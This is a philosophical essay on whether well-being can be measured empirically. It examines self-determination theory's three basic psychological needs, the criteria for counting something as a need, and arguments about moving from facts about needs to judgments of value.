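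Fumagalli wants a division of labour in which philosophers decide what well-being is and scientists develop measures based on their theories. He calls it "reformed" because he accepts some of the coherentists' criticisms of the traditional version. Philosophers should produce theories that are relevant to the science as it is practised, and researchers may sometimes have to use more than one theory. But he denies that facts about what can be measured bear directly on what well-being is. For example, it is easier to find out what people actually want than what they would want if they were well informed. This might be a reason to use actual preferences in a particular study, but it does not make it more plausible that people benefit from getting what they mistakenly want. Fumagalli would therefore have scientists check the students' questionnaire and report the depression, and philosophers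 decide whether to reject the theory.

Fumagalli responds to the worry that philosophers disagree about well-being by pointing out that their theories often agree in practice, for instance that health usually makes people better off. This does not help much with the students, about whom the theories disagree. He admits that his approach has difficulty with trade-offs, such as those between health and happiness, but replies that every other approach does too.

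He objects that coherentists can make many different combinations of theories and findings fit together, and have no agreed way to choose among them. Different disciplines may reach different combinations, each coherent in itself. He adds that in hard cases, such as whether satisfying morally questionable preferences benefits people, coherentists rely on philosophical theories anyway, not on correlations.

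This last objection seems right, but Fumagalli's own claims are in some tension. He wants definitions of well-being to fit the best empirical findings, yet he denies that empirical research is directly relevant to defining it. Perhaps the best way to reconcile these claims is to say that evidence is indirectly relevant, because it can undermine people's reasons for holding a theory. Suppose that a philosopher believes that developing one's mind is good for people partly because the scholars she knows seem contented. If she learns that they are no more contented than anyone else, she should be less confident in her view. Evidence of this kind probably ought to influence philosophers more than it does, but it cannot settle a disagreement about well-being between people who agree about all the facts.

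### A case that evidence leaves open

A hedonist could accept everything Bishop says about psychology, including that positive networks exist, that confidence, friendship and success reinforce each other, and that positive psychologists study these networks. She would differ from him only in thinking that networks are good for people because they usually produce pleasure. Since she and Bishop would agree about what causes what, they would predict the same correlations in every survey, and any study that supported one of them would support the other equally.

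They may still disagree about the painter. Her determination leads to good paintings, and the paintings convince her that she is doing the one thing worth doing, which keeps her determined. This network is strong enough that she has twice turned down a salaried post, and much of it consists of things she values. Bishop discusses a similar case in *Feelin' Groovy*, another Brains Blog post. Sue has a self-sustaining network of close relationships, professional success and projects she values, but she is miserable and feels no pleasure. Bishop accepts that Sue has well-being, and says that the theory's power to explain the science makes up for an occasional counterintuitive result. So he could say that the painter is doing fairly well, though she would do better if she slept, while the hedonist would say that she is doing badly.

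Here Bishop cannot appeal to how well his theory explains the science, because the hedonist has the same explanations. She might even claim that her theory is simpler, since it explains what is good for people by pleasure alone. He could answer that his view of the painter fits common sense better than hers, but he claimed only that his theory fits common sense as well as its rivals do, and the hedonist's view of Sue fits it better than his. Even if the painter's sister knew all the data, she would still have to judge for herself whether work that the painter loves, but that makes her miserable, is good for her before deciding whether to urge her to take the teaching post.

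## How did psychologists arrive at three basic needs?

The painter's sister might leave theories of well-being aside and ask what the painter needs. Researchers who work on self-determination theory (SDT) think psychology can help her answer that. In everyday speech, "need" often means little more than a strong wish, as when a teenager says she needs a new phone. SDT researchers use the word more as a nutritionist would. People need vitamins even if they don't want them, because they become ill without them. In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan define needs as psychological nutriments that people require by nature to keep growing, stay whole and be well.

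Psychologists drew on two older traditions. In the 1940s, Clark Hull traced behaviour to bodily needs such as food, water and sex, which push an animal to act until it has satisfied them. His theory did not explain curiosity or vigorous play well. Henry Murray, writing in 1938, treated needs as psychological but defined them so broadly that almost any motive counted, including greed and self-abasement. Deci and Ryan kept Hull's idea that needs are innate and that people suffer when they go unmet, and applied it to psychological needs. By this definition, self-abasement is not a need, because plenty of people stay healthy without it.

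Autonomy and competence first came up in research on why people do things for their own sake. Positive feedback made people more interested in an activity, apparently because they felt capable. Offering them a reward for something they already enjoyed could make them less interested, and SDT researchers think the reward weakened their sense of acting by choice. Researchers added relatedness when they asked how people come to value dull activities, and found that people do so more readily if they feel close to whoever is encouraging them.

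In SDT, autonomy is the experience of acting willingly and endorsing what one does. On a typical questionnaire, people rate how much choice and freedom they feel in what they do. Competence is the experience of being effective, and people might rate how confident they are that they can do things well. Relatedness is the experience of close and caring connection, and people might rate how far the people they care about also care about them. Researchers also ask about frustration of these needs, which is worse than a lack of satisfaction. A woman with few friends has little relatedness, but if her colleagues shut her out, they frustrate her need for it.

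Autonomy in this sense differs from independence. A daughter who follows her parents' advice because she trusts it acts autonomously, but a man who lives alone only because his family thinks he should be independent may not.

### What a candidate has to show

SDT researchers treat the list as open and have published criteria for adding needs to it. A 2020 version has five basic criteria and four that follow from them.

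| Criterion | What researchers must show about a candidate | Does it refer to wellness? |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | It concerns the mind, unlike hunger or thirst | No |
| Essential | Satisfying it promotes growth, integrity and wellness; frustrating it makes ill-being more likely | Yes |
| Inherent | It evolved as part of human nature | No |
| Distinct | It has its own kind of experience and is not a by-product of another need | No |
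| Universal | People benefit from it whatever their age, culture or personality, and whether or not they value it | Yes, in "benefit" |
| Pervasive | Its benefits and costs show up in many areas, including thought, behaviour and the body | Yes, in "benefits and costs" |
| Specific | People can point to concrete experiences and behaviour that satisfy it | No |
| Directional | It leads people to seek some activities and avoid others | No |
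| Explanatory | It accounts for how social surroundings help or harm people's development | Yes, in "help or harm" |

Researchers can look for evidence on every row, though finding out how a need evolved is much harder than finding out whether people mention it when they describe their lives. For four of the rows, they must first decide what well-being is. *Clarifying the Concept of Well-Being* (Martela and Sheldon, 2019) uses a shorter list of four conditions, all of which refer to well-being. Satisfying a need must improve people's mood, bring lasting benefits such as health, explain why various activities and surroundings make people feel better, and have these effects across cultures.

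### Ten candidates and four countries

Sheldon and other colleagues had compared ten candidate needs in 2001. In three studies, they asked people to describe very satisfying events in their lives and to rate how prominent each of the ten had been. Autonomy, competence and relatedness were consistently among the top four, both in prominence and in how strongly they were associated with good feelings about the event. Money and luxury, popularity, physical thriving and self-actualisation were less important. The pattern was much the same for Americans and South Koreans. The three needs could have done badly in this test, so the results are evidence for them, at least as ingredients of events that people find satisfying.

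Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014), in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, tested whether people benefit from satisfying a need they don't care about. They first surveyed 685 adolescents in Belgium and China. Satisfying the needs for autonomy and competence was in each case associated with well-being after allowing for the other needs, and the association was no stronger among those who valued the need more. They then surveyed 1,051 people, on average 20 years old, in Belgium, China, the United States and Peru. This time the satisfaction of each of the three needs separately predicted well-being, and the frustration of each separately predicted ill-being. These associations were equivalent across the four countries and did not depend on how much people wanted to satisfy the need.

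Before comparing countries, Chen and colleagues checked that their questionnaire had measurement equivalence, meaning that its items relate to the underlying need in the same way in every country. Without this check, a weaker link in Peru might only mean that Peruvians understood the question about freedom differently.

Many other researchers have found similar links. Martela (2025), in *What is positive psychological functioning?*, counts twelve meta-analyses that Ryan and colleagues reviewed in 2022, covering groups such as employees, athletes and older people. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, which reduces the influence of chance but does not remove a fault that most of the studies share.

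### What the correlations leave open

One likely fault is that the same people usually rate both how well their needs are met and their well-being, so the halo bias that worries Schimmack could make the two scores correlate even if friendship doesn't improve well-being.

Even if people report accurately, poor sleep may lower need satisfaction, rather than the reverse. In one experiment, volunteers who slept only five hours a night for three nights reported less need satisfaction by the end. The painter sleeps badly, so her low relatedness score may partly result from that. But when researchers followed university students over a semester, need satisfaction predicted later sleep, and sleep did not predict later need satisfaction. Both effects may be real but occur over different periods.

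Experiments give better evidence about causes. Martela and Sheldon describe one in which people learned a game under eight conditions, with or without support for each of the three needs. Each kind of support improved their mood, their performance and their interest in the game. These short-term effects make it more plausible that the needs affect how people feel over a year. Martela and Sheldon also cite longitudinal studies in which need satisfaction helped to explain later changes in well-being.

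None of this evidence tests SDT's strongest claim, which is that people cannot do without any of the three. Deci and Ryan write that "one or two are not enough" for psychological health, and that there are no cases of optimal, healthy development in which a need was neglected. The usual statistical models add up the contributions of the needs, so a person can make up for a lack of one with plenty of another. Suppose researchers find that well-being, on a scale from 1 to 5, is best predicted by

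1 + 0.3 × autonomy + 0.3 × competence + 0.2 × relatedness,

with each need also scored from 1 to 5. If the painter scores 5, 5 and 1, the formula predicts 4.2 for her. Someone who scores 3.5 on all three gets only 3.8. In such a study every need would make its own contribution, just as SDT researchers expect, and yet a very lonely person could do better than a moderately satisfied one. To test whether relatedness is necessary, researchers would have to look for people with almost none who are thriving anyway. A few hermits would count for more here than another thousand students.

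### How far does universality extend?

A need should be universal "across cultural contexts", which Martela and Sheldon take to include hunter-gatherers as well as people in modern cities. Young people in four countries are a small part of that range. The second survey by Chen and colleagues averaged about 260 people per country, which is enough to reveal large differences between countries but could miss small ones. It may also provide little evidence about people who really don't want close relationships, if it included hardly any of them.

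Other studies include a wider range of people but are less precise. Louis Tay and Ed Diener used survey data from 123 countries and found that autonomy, competence and relatedness were each associated with well-being, and mostly remained so after allowing for income, food and safety. Chen and colleagues object that Tay and Diener's questions were not designed to measure the needs as SDT defines them, and that earlier studies of several countries had not directly compared how much people in each country benefit from having these needs met. Among adolescent girls in Malawi, some of whom lacked enough food or clean water, those whose psychological needs were better satisfied had higher self-esteem. This counts against the idea that psychological needs matter only to people who are comfortable.

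Autonomy is the most disputed of the three needs. Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues found in 1999 that satisfaction with oneself and one's autonomy predicted life satisfaction better in individualistic countries than in others. Self-determination theory researchers reply that cross-cultural psychologists often mean independence when they write about autonomy. Researchers could distinguish how willingly adolescents in Belgium, China and Greece made decisions from how independently they made them. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that willingness is more closely related to well-being than independence is.

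This is a good answer, but it makes the theory harder to apply. If following an elder's advice satisfies the need for autonomy in one country and defying it does so in another, a teacher or minister who knows that everyone needs autonomy still has to find out what satisfies that need where she works.

### Lists that psychologists could have drawn up

The 2001 comparison could easily have produced four needs. Self-esteem was also prominent in satisfying events, but SDT researchers left it out because it fails the test of distinctness. They argue that people mostly worry about their worth when another need is frustrated, and that self-esteem results from satisfying the other needs. This may be right, but it relies on a theory about how these experiences are connected. A psychologist who thought self-esteem was fundamental could interpret the same ratings differently.

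The outcome also depends on which candidate needs psychologists test and which events they ask people to recall. The ten candidates did not include beneficence, the feeling of having a good effect on others, or the feeling of being a moral person. Another team later repeated the method with morality included, and asked people to recall meaningful events and times when they were at their best, as well as satisfying events. In these events, people's sense of being moral was often satisfied as well as the three established needs, or better. Psychologists who start with the most satisfying events are already partly assuming that satisfaction is the sign of a need.

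Early evidence supported counting beneficence as a need. People who felt that they helped others reported higher well-being, even after researchers controlled for the three needs. Martela and Ryan then studied the frustration of beneficence, which means feeling that one has harmed others. It was associated with ill-being, but not once they accounted for the frustration of the other needs. They concluded that beneficence improves people's lives but is not a need. Martela now describes the evidence on beneficence frustration as inconclusive.

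By this standard, if people could harm others without feeling any worse, that would be a reason to say they have no need to do good. An Aristotelian would say instead that such people are doing badly without knowing it.

Researchers also disagree about novelty. Two teams found in 2020 that it contributes to well-being beyond the three needs. One team, which counted variety as part of novelty, found that the benefit did not depend on how much people liked new things. The other defined novelty more narrowly and found some signs that people who are open to experience benefit more, which would be evidence against a universal need for novelty.

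The number of needs also depends on how finely researchers divide them. SDT researchers have suggested that relatedness might have a giving side and a receiving side, which would make beneficence part of an existing need. They could then accept all the new evidence and still have three needs.

Psychologists outside SDT have drawn up longer lists. Ryff studied what earlier theorists had written about good psychological functioning and proposed six dimensions: self-acceptance, positive relations with others, autonomy, environmental mastery, purpose in life and personal growth. Positive relations, autonomy and environmental mastery resemble SDT's three needs. Martela classes self-acceptance as an attitude and purpose as an experience rather than as needs, and admits that personal growth is hard to place.

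Her list is one of many. Martela and Sheldon found at least 45 ways of measuring eudaimonic well-being, which together use 63 different constructs, from serenity and hope to volunteering and material satisfaction. Another team compared five widely used questionnaires and found no element common to all of them. When researchers measure eudaimonic well-being and pleasant feeling as passing states of mind, the correlation has ranged from −0.3 to 0.8, depending on the measures. Autonomy, competence and relatedness are among the constructs that researchers use most often, but this may show only that psychologists have similar ideas about a good life.

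Martela and Sheldon think the field should put needs at the centre, because researchers at least have criteria for them. Martela extends this approach to what he calls positive psychological functioning. To count as part of it, something must cause people to feel better and evaluate their lives more highly, be linked to long-term well-being and success in everyday tasks, and have these effects in all cultures. He thinks some attitudes, such as optimism, self-esteem and mindfulness, may qualify along with the needs. Optimism was associated with well-being in surveys of 61 and of 142 countries. On self-esteem, he cites a review which found that the need for positive self-regard, as psychologists usually understand it, is rooted in North American culture.

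These criteria make the field more orderly and give researchers better reasons than taste for rejecting a proposed need. They do so by treating some outcomes as the test for everything else.

### Do the well-being scores choose the needs?

This raises a worry about circularity, which has four steps.

1. A candidate is a basic need only if satisfying it leads to well-being and frustrating it leads to ill-being.
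2. Researchers mostly judge this by scores for things like mood, life satisfaction, vitality and depression.
3. Anyone who treats those scores as measures of well-being makes a value judgment about what it is to be well.
4. With a different judgment, researchers might have admitted different needs. The list therefore depends on the judgment, and nobody can use the list to support it.

A contemplative order might believe that a person does well to the extent that she knows God. If its members tested candidate needs by whether meeting them helped people know God, solitude might qualify and relatedness might not. They could accept every correlation in the SDT literature and still think that SDT researchers had found only what people need to be cheerful.

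The research is still informative despite this worry, because researchers who have chosen the scores still have to find out what affects them. Money and popularity, for example, turned out to matter less than many people would have guessed. But the worry is a problem for anyone who hopes that needs will correct the narrowness of satisfaction and mood. Martela and Sheldon count motives and activities as eudaimonic only if they tend to make people feel better or more satisfied. This excludes anything that is good for people but leaves them no happier, such as learning a painful truth about one's family. Martela and Ryan (2023) recommend that governments include the three needs in national accounts of well-being, and governments that did so would also adopt this judgment.

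Martela and Sheldon defend using mood and satisfaction as measures because they are nearly free of content. Asking people how they feel does not presuppose any particular religion, lifestyle or form of government, so it gives researchers a relatively neutral way to compare them. This seems fair when comparing two religions that both promise contentment, but it is not neutral between either of them and the contemplative order, whose members don't think contentment is the goal.

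Deci and Ryan instead assume that human beings naturally tend towards vitality, integration and health, and that this tendency weakens when conditions are bad. We learn that plants need water by seeing them flourish with it and wither without it, and nobody thinks this depends on the botanist's values. In the same way, vitality, health and integrity would be signs that a person is functioning as human beings do, whatever she or the psychologist prefers. Martela compares this to a heart, which functions properly when it pumps blood. He acknowledges that any account of functioning is "inescapably rooted in an implicit or explicit account of human nature".

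The reply is strongest for health. SDT researchers have linked need frustration to binge eating, poor sleep, higher blood pressure and bodily markers of stress. Hedonists, desire theorists and most religious believers agree that these are usually bad for people, if only because of their consequences. Accepting a candidate need because it predicted such outcomes would therefore depend little on any disputed theory of the good life.

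Integrity provides weaker support because, in SDT, it involves acting in ways that one endorses as one's own, which is very close to how SDT researchers define autonomy. If people with more autonomy turn out to have more integrity, this is partly a result of the definitions. A similar problem arises with the "fully functioning person", since SDT researchers argue that the three needs are part of the idea of such a person.

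The appeal to function also doesn't remove the value judgment. Someone has to say what a human being's function is, and people don't agree about that as they do about the function of a heart. Evolution doesn't settle the question. Martela and Sheldon mention survival and reproduction among the long-term benefits that a need should bring, but few people think a painter is doing badly because she has no children. Deci and Ryan say that the defensive habits people develop under bad conditions, such as withdrawing concern from others, "no doubt also have functional utility". A child who stops confiding in parents who mock her is coping as well as her situation allows. We can call her withdrawal a failure of functioning only if we judge that openness is better for her.

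The list of needs depends on a view of what it is to be well, as the worry implies, but almost everybody shares much of that view. The dispute is about cases that the shared part doesn't settle. Suppose the painter scores high on autonomy and competence and very low on relatedness. According to Deci and Ryan, this must harm her somehow, and her bad nights seem to confirm it. But if she slept well and had plenty of energy, an SDT researcher could still say that her growth or integrity had suffered. To make the claim refutable, the researcher would have to say beforehand which signs of health a person without company should lack.

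## Does needing something give a reason to provide it?

Suppose SDT researchers do say beforehand what should go wrong for people without close company, and turn out to be right. A large, careful study finds that people with frustrated relatedness become depressed, and that supporting their relatedness prevents it. The painter's sister hears about the study and decides that she ought to visit more often. A health minister hears about it and pays for a befriending scheme. Both have reasoned roughly like this:

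1. People with frustrated relatedness tend to become depressed.
2. Therefore, there is reason to support their relatedness.

This inference isn't valid as it stands. Suppose another study found that people with frustrated relatedness tend to keep longer diaries. We wouldn't conclude that there is reason to support their relatedness in order to shorten their diaries, though the argument has the same form. Most of us accept the argument about depression because we already believe that depression is bad for people.

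In 1740, the philosopher David Hume complained about this kind of step. Writers on morality, he said, would make claims about what *is* the case and then go on to make claims about what *ought* to be, without explaining how they got from one to the other. Philosophers usually draw the logical lesson that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what is good or what anyone should do.

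More findings from the study can't supply the missing premise. If the researchers asked participants whether they dislike being depressed, nearly all would say yes, but the argument would then need the premise that what people dislike is bad for them. If the researchers showed that depressed people lose their jobs and die younger, the argument would need the premise that these things are bad. Each new finding adds an effect of depression, and someone still has to judge whether that effect is bad.

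This point matters little for depression, since the rival theories of well-being agree that depression is usually bad for people. It matters more for outcomes like growth or integrity, which a contemplative order might understand quite differently from a psychologist.

### Who has to act?

Once we add that depression is bad for people, we can conclude that there is a reason to prevent it. It doesn't follow that preventing it is the sister's job or the minister's. A lonely man has a reason of self-interest to look for friends, but whether anyone else has to befriend him is a moral question. Curren and Ryan (2020) distinguish these two kinds of reason in *Moral self-determination*, although Ryan co-founded SDT.

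The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes several views about who is obliged to meet a need. Soran Reader held that a need obliges someone to help only if they have a moral relationship with the person in need. This seems to wrongly exclude a stranger who has collapsed in the street, so Reader counted even a brief encounter as a relationship. But an unconscious person hardly takes part in an encounter, and a passer-by has to help simply because she is nearby and can. On a more moderate view, everyone is obliged to meet extreme needs, but only people who already have a connection with the person are obliged to meet psychological needs, such as the need for love. The sister, but not the minister, would then have to do something about the painter's loneliness. Kimberley Brownlee disagrees, arguing that we all have a duty to associate with people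 who are deprived of company if nobody else has a special responsibility for them.

Relatedness is also awkward to provide out of duty. Curren and Ryan discuss the philosopher Michael Stocker's case of a hospital patient who is delighted by a visitor until he realises that the visitor came only because he thought he should. SDT researchers have evidence that a helper's motive matters. In *Building a Science of Motivated Persons*, Ryan, Deci and colleagues describe research on people with chronic pain whose partners reported each day why they had helped. On days when the partners helped more willingly, both people felt better and they argued less. The partners may have been more willing on good days, but if their willingness did make the difference, a minister who pressed people into visiting the lonely could spend a lot of money without meeting the need.

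Even a clear need may not be a reason to provide a particular thing that would meet it. Suppose a burglar feels competent whenever he opens a difficult safe. If competence is good for people, then burglary does him some good, but nobody has a reason to provide him with safes to break into. Philosophers who write about needs distinguish a need from its satisfiers, the things that would meet it. There may be reason to help the burglar feel competent at something else, such as repairing locks.

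These hard questions arise only if some things are good or bad for people. Philosophers have tried several ways to get from facts about what people need to judgments about what is good or bad for them.

### Needed for what?

The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1965 that every claim of need is short for "A needs X in order to Y", and that any reason to provide X comes from Y. "Mary needs a hat", for example, leaves out what she needs it for, which might be to avoid sunburn. An arsonist may need a match to start a fire, but this gives nobody a reason to hand him one. Barry admitted that in central cases, such as health, everyone knows what the purpose is, but he still thought that the only interesting questions were about the purposes.

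On this view, the finding about loneliness means that people need relatedness to avoid depression. Psychologists can test that claim like any other claim about means, and there is reason to support relatedness to the extent that there is reason to prevent depression. The claim has the same structure as the conditional findings that Nagel's followers recommend, and it too lets researchers avoid pretending that the data include the value judgment.

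In *A Self-Determination Theory account of Self-Authorship*, Arvanitis and Kalliris (2017) use "self-authorship" to mean living by one's own principles, values and choices. They argue that if supporting self-authorship is a main goal of public policy, governments should design policies around what sustains people's interest in activities and helps them make rules and values their own. Rewards can make people less interested in what they already enjoy, so a government that wants its citizens to shape their own lives has a reason to be careful with rewards. A government that only wants people to pay their taxes on time may have no such reason, and the research does not show that it is wrong to want only that.

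The main objection is that this approach doesn't get us from facts to values, because we still have to find the value elsewhere. It is also unclear whose purposes count. If a person needs only what serves his own purposes, then a depressed man who no longer cares whether he recovers doesn't need company, yet he seems to need it more than anyone. If recovery counts because it is worth having whether or not he cares about it, then we have assumed the value judgment we were trying to derive.

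### Needing as being harmed without

It would be bizarre to ask what a baby needs a clean nappy for. David Wiggins takes this as a sign that "need" has two senses. In the instrumental sense, we need something for a purpose, which can be almost anything. In what he calls the categorical sense, to need something is to be harmed by going without it. Avoiding harm is then part of what we mean when we say that the baby needs changing, not a further aim that explains the need.

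Wiggins thinks the needs with real moral weight are those he calls vital. Going without them would be bad for the person, they are hard to change, and almost nothing else would do instead. Relatedness probably qualifies, if loneliness harms people. Chen and colleagues found that young people benefit from relatedness regardless of how much they want it, and it's hard to think of a substitute.

Harry Frankfurt similarly tried to explain why needs have a moral force that mere desires lack. A stamp collector needs one more stamp only because he wants a complete set, and he could stop wanting it. An addict needs a drug because of a desire he can't get rid of. A sick man needs medicine whatever he wants. Frankfurt thought that only needs like the last two, where going without harms the person, have this moral force. SDT researchers would say that people need relatedness as the sick man needs medicine,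 whatever they want.

If Wiggins is right, "need" is a thick concept, and accepting that people need relatedness already means accepting that lacking it is bad for them. But the study found that lonely people become depressed, and to conclude from this that they need relatedness in Wiggins's sense, we have to judge that depression is a harm. So we still have to add a value judgment to the facts, but we do it when we decide that people need relatedness, rather than when we conclude that lacking it is bad for them.

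Self-determination theory (SDT) defines needs partly by what wellness requires, which makes it easy to move from what people need to what is good for them without noticing the gap. If "wellness" just means high scores on certain questionnaires, studies can show that people need relatedness, but it doesn't follow that relatedness is good for them. That does follow if "wellness" means really doing well, but the studies alone haven't shown that people need relatedness in this sense. If an argument uses the first meaning for its evidence and the second for its conclusion, the conclusion doesn't follow.

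Wiggins's definition also doesn't say what counts as harm. Soper, in *A Theory of Human Need*, observes that relativists don't mind the claim that everyone needs to avoid serious harm. They object when someone specifies what those needs are, or what everybody must have to meet them. A list of three needs is specific enough to provoke that objection.

### Good specimens

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), the philosopher Philippa Foot looked for a standard of evaluation in facts about living things. She began with plants and animals. An oak with feeble, shallow roots is defective, because oaks need strong roots to stand up. A wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective too, because wolves live by hunting together. These evaluations depend on how oaks and wolves live, not on anyone's preferences. Foot thought we evaluate people in the same way. Human beings can't live well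 together unless they can rely on each other's promises, so there is something wrong with a man who breaks his word whenever it suits him.

Someone who agreed with Foot could say that human beings live in families and groups and depend on each other throughout their lives, so a person without close ties lacks something human beings need. Her depression would be a sign of this, as wilting is in a plant. No extra premise seems necessary.

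This approach has trouble with evolved tendencies that are bad for us. Craving sugar and fat helped our ancestors when food was scarce, but now it makes many people ill. Foot used "function" to mean the part a trait plays in how members of the species live, not how it evolved. Overeating does nothing for people who have plenty of food, so she need not call the craving good. Hostility to outsiders is a harder case for her, because it seems to be as typical of human beings as friendship is and may still help to hold groups together.

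Foot could reply that human good differs from animal good because people can think about how to live. She denied, for instance, that someone who chooses not to have children is defective. This seems right, but it means that facts about our species are not enough to settle what is good for people. We also need a view about which typical human tendencies people have reason to follow.

Foot's idea faces a further difficulty as an account of well-being. When a worker honeybee stings a bear, the sting usually tears out of her body and she dies. Stinging is what a good worker bee does, but it isn't good for her. Similarly, close ties might make someone a good specimen of humanity without making her own life better. We would need another argument to show that they benefit her.

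### One property with two names

Perhaps being good for someone is the same thing as having some natural property, such as satisfying that person's psychological needs. If so, a study showing that lonely people are short of need satisfaction would also show that they are short of what is good for them.

In 1903, G. E. Moore published an argument against all such proposals. Someone who understands the words can still ask, "This is pleasant, but is it good?", but nobody who understands the words wonders whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore inferred that goodness isn't pleasantness, and that the same test rules out every other natural property. "All her psychological needs are satisfied, but is her life good for her?" also seems a sensible question, so by Moore's reasoning need satisfaction isn't well-being either.

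The usual reply is that people discovered some identities by investigation. Someone in ancient Athens could have understood the word "water" and still wondered what water was made of, even though it was H₂O all along. Moore's question therefore shows only that two expressions differ in meaning, and they may still refer to the same thing. Bishop relies on this kind of reply when he identifies well-being with positive networks.

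The reply defeats Moore's argument as a general proof, but it doesn't show that any particular identity holds. Chemists could find out what water was because everyone agreed on the samples, such as the stuff in rivers and rain. They also wanted to know why it boiled and froze as it did. People who disagree about well-being also disagree about some of the samples of it, including the painter.

The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons have a related objection about morality, which also applies to well-being. Suppose people in two countries use the phrase "good for her", but in one country their use of it closely follows pleasure, and in the other it follows need satisfaction. If the phrase referred to whatever property its use followed, a visitor from one country could say that solitude was bad for a woman, a local in the other could deny it, and both could be right because they would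 be talking about different things. That is what we say when two countries use one word for different liquids. But the visitor and the local seem to disagree about how the woman should live, and they would still disagree after someone explained the difference in usage.

### Evidence that something is bad

Anderson thinks people make too much of Hume's point. She accepts that factual statements may never entail a value judgment. But evidence doesn't entail scientific theories either, since a theory always goes beyond the observations that support it. For her, Hume's point merely puts value judgments "on a logical par with scientific hypotheses". Scientists judge a theory by how well the evidence supports it, even though the evidence doesn't entail it.

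Anderson's main example of evidence for value judgments is emotional experience. She imagines Diane, who goes into politics eager for its challenges and the chance to achieve something. Diane finds that the backbiting wears her down, raising money makes her feel compromised, and her victories feel hollow. She concludes that politics isn't a worthwhile career for her. Anderson argues that Diane's feelings can count as evidence because they meet three conditions. They represent politics as being a certain way. They are independent of what she already believed and wanted, since they came as an unwelcome surprise. And they can be mistaken. If her ally Sharon persuades her that one apparently empty victory has changed the whole debate, Diane has a reason to discount her disappointment. Anderson thinks it would be dogmatic for Diane to ignore feelings that had passed such tests.

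Anderson found this approach in a study of divorce by the psychologist Abigail Stewart and her colleagues. Earlier researchers had shown that women were usually poorer after divorce. Stewart's team also asked the women how they felt about their finances, and many were pleased because they now controlled the money they had. Seventy per cent thought that their personalities had improved. Income figures alone would not have shown these views. However, people who have been through something hard may want to believe that it improved them.

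Applied to loneliness, Anderson's argument does not require the missing premise to be an axiom. We believe that loneliness is bad for people because lonely people find it miserable, most of them are relieved when it ends, and these reactions usually persist after reflection. Like a scientific hypothesis, this belief could turn out to be wrong in some cases.

A critic could object that misery counts as evidence only if we assume that how something feels is a guide to how good it is. Someone who thinks that God sends loneliness to improve people won't accept that assumption. Anderson can reply that all evidence depends on assumptions, just as a doctor reading a thermometer assumes that mercury expands when it gets hot. This reply works well against anyone who says that facts can never bear on values, but less well against the believer, who has his own assumption about what suffering shows.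 He and Anderson can't settle their disagreement by looking at more misery.

Anderson also makes an exception for emotions that drugs or depression have dulled, which matters here because the lonely people in the study were depressed. A depressed man's feeling that his friends aren't worth seeing is poor evidence that they aren't. Researchers would learn more from lonely people who are not yet depressed, or from people who have recovered and can compare. Feelings are also mostly evidence about what is worthwhile for the person who has them. Anderson says that boredom with a hobby shows it isn't worthwhile "at least for those of us who find it boring". That is much weaker than the claim that everyone needs relatedness, whether or not they value it.

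### Which of these do SDT researchers rely on?

SDT researchers seldom set out an argument of this kind, so we have to go by what they write about the foundations of their theory. In *Self-Determination Theory*, Ryan and Deci (2017) rely on the assumption that people naturally develop well in a "good enough" environment. They recognise that people can be apathetic and cruel, but think these traits usually appear when surroundings thwart people's needs.

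This is close to Foot's view, with psychology supplying the account of how human beings live. It also offers an answer to the problem of bad evolved tendencies. Ryan and colleagues cite some evidence for it. In a study of more than a thousand children, those with controlling mothers were more likely to remain aggressive as they grew up, after allowing for the child's temperament and sex and for divorce. In an experiment, researchers told participants to leave someone out of an online ball game. Most obeyed, but felt distressed and thought they had not acted freely.

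These findings suggest that cruelty and thwarted needs often go together. They don't show that kindness belongs to human nature and cruelty distorts it, since people act in both ways under some conditions. Ryan and Deci use "good enough" environment to mean one that supports the basic needs, so they have already decided which conditions bring out our nature properly.

They also treat needs much as Wiggins and Frankfurt do, and compare them to vitamin C, without which people get scurvy whether or not they value it. The comparison shows that the effects of deprivation don't depend on what a person values, but not that those effects are bad for the person. The difference hardly matters for scurvy, since nobody wants bleeding gums, but it does matter for a loss of "integrity" or "growth."

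Ryan and Deci need some value judgment because they want to criticise as well as describe. They call their theory "inherently critical", since it compares families, workplaces and political systems by how well they support human thriving. They deny that it is relativistic and say that it "hits bedrock" in certain universals. A psychologist who claimed only that some workplaces produce higher vitality scores could not criticise the others without adding that vitality is good for workers. Ryan and Deci believe this, but they present it as part of a scientific account of human nature, so a reader could easily mistake it for a finding.

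Arvanitis and Kalliris show how hard it is to keep a reason conditional on a person's goals. They discuss a 1972 case in which the United States Supreme Court considered whether Amish parents could take their children out of school after a certain age. They write that SDT implies no judgment of the Amish way of life, but that the evidence for supporting basic needs in education is overwhelming, so the state should ensure that all citizens can develop the abilities that help them satisfy their needs and lead good lives. They want the state to offer options without imposing them. But an Amish father who doesn't share the goal of self-authorship could accept all the evidence and still reject the policy. Arvanitis and Kalliris even propose that the state resolve disputes about values by looking at the effects on people's needs. They acknowledge that SDT includes a view of what a good life is,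 and that they do not aim for political neutrality.

SDT researchers would probably do better to rely on Anderson's argument than on claims about human nature. They have decades of data on how people feel when others control, belittle or reject them, and those feelings are evidence that such treatment is bad for people. They would have to accept that the evidence is weaker for some outcomes than others, and that it might not hold for everyone.

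### A contented hermit

Suppose a woman has lived alone in the hills for twenty years. She prays, keeps bees, and sees a delivery driver once a month. She sleeps well and is usually cheerful, but she gets the lowest possible score for relatedness on the questionnaire. Does she need company?

Barry would ask what she needs company for. It serves none of her purposes and would interrupt her prayers. If doctors found that isolation was damaging her heart, she would need company to stay healthy, and would have a reason to seek it to the extent that she wanted to live longer.

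For Wiggins, whether she has the need depends on whether she is being harmed. She has no depression that would be evidence of harm, so anyone who insists that she is worse off in some hidden way is inferring the harm from the need. That is circular, because the harm was supposed to show that she had the need.

Foot's approach could support either view of whether a person who lives without others is defective. Human beings are social animals, so such a person might seem as defective as a wolf that doesn't hunt with its pack. But Foot allowed that people can have good reasons to forgo things that are normal for their species, such as having children, and a religious vocation may be such a reason.

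If well-being is identical to the satisfaction of the three needs, then the hermit lacks a large part of it, however cheerful she is. Yet it seems very reasonable to ask whether her lack of close relationships is bad for her. That doesn't refute the identity, for the same reason that Moore's argument doesn't. But a defender of the identity would have to explain why we should trust it more than what we know about her.

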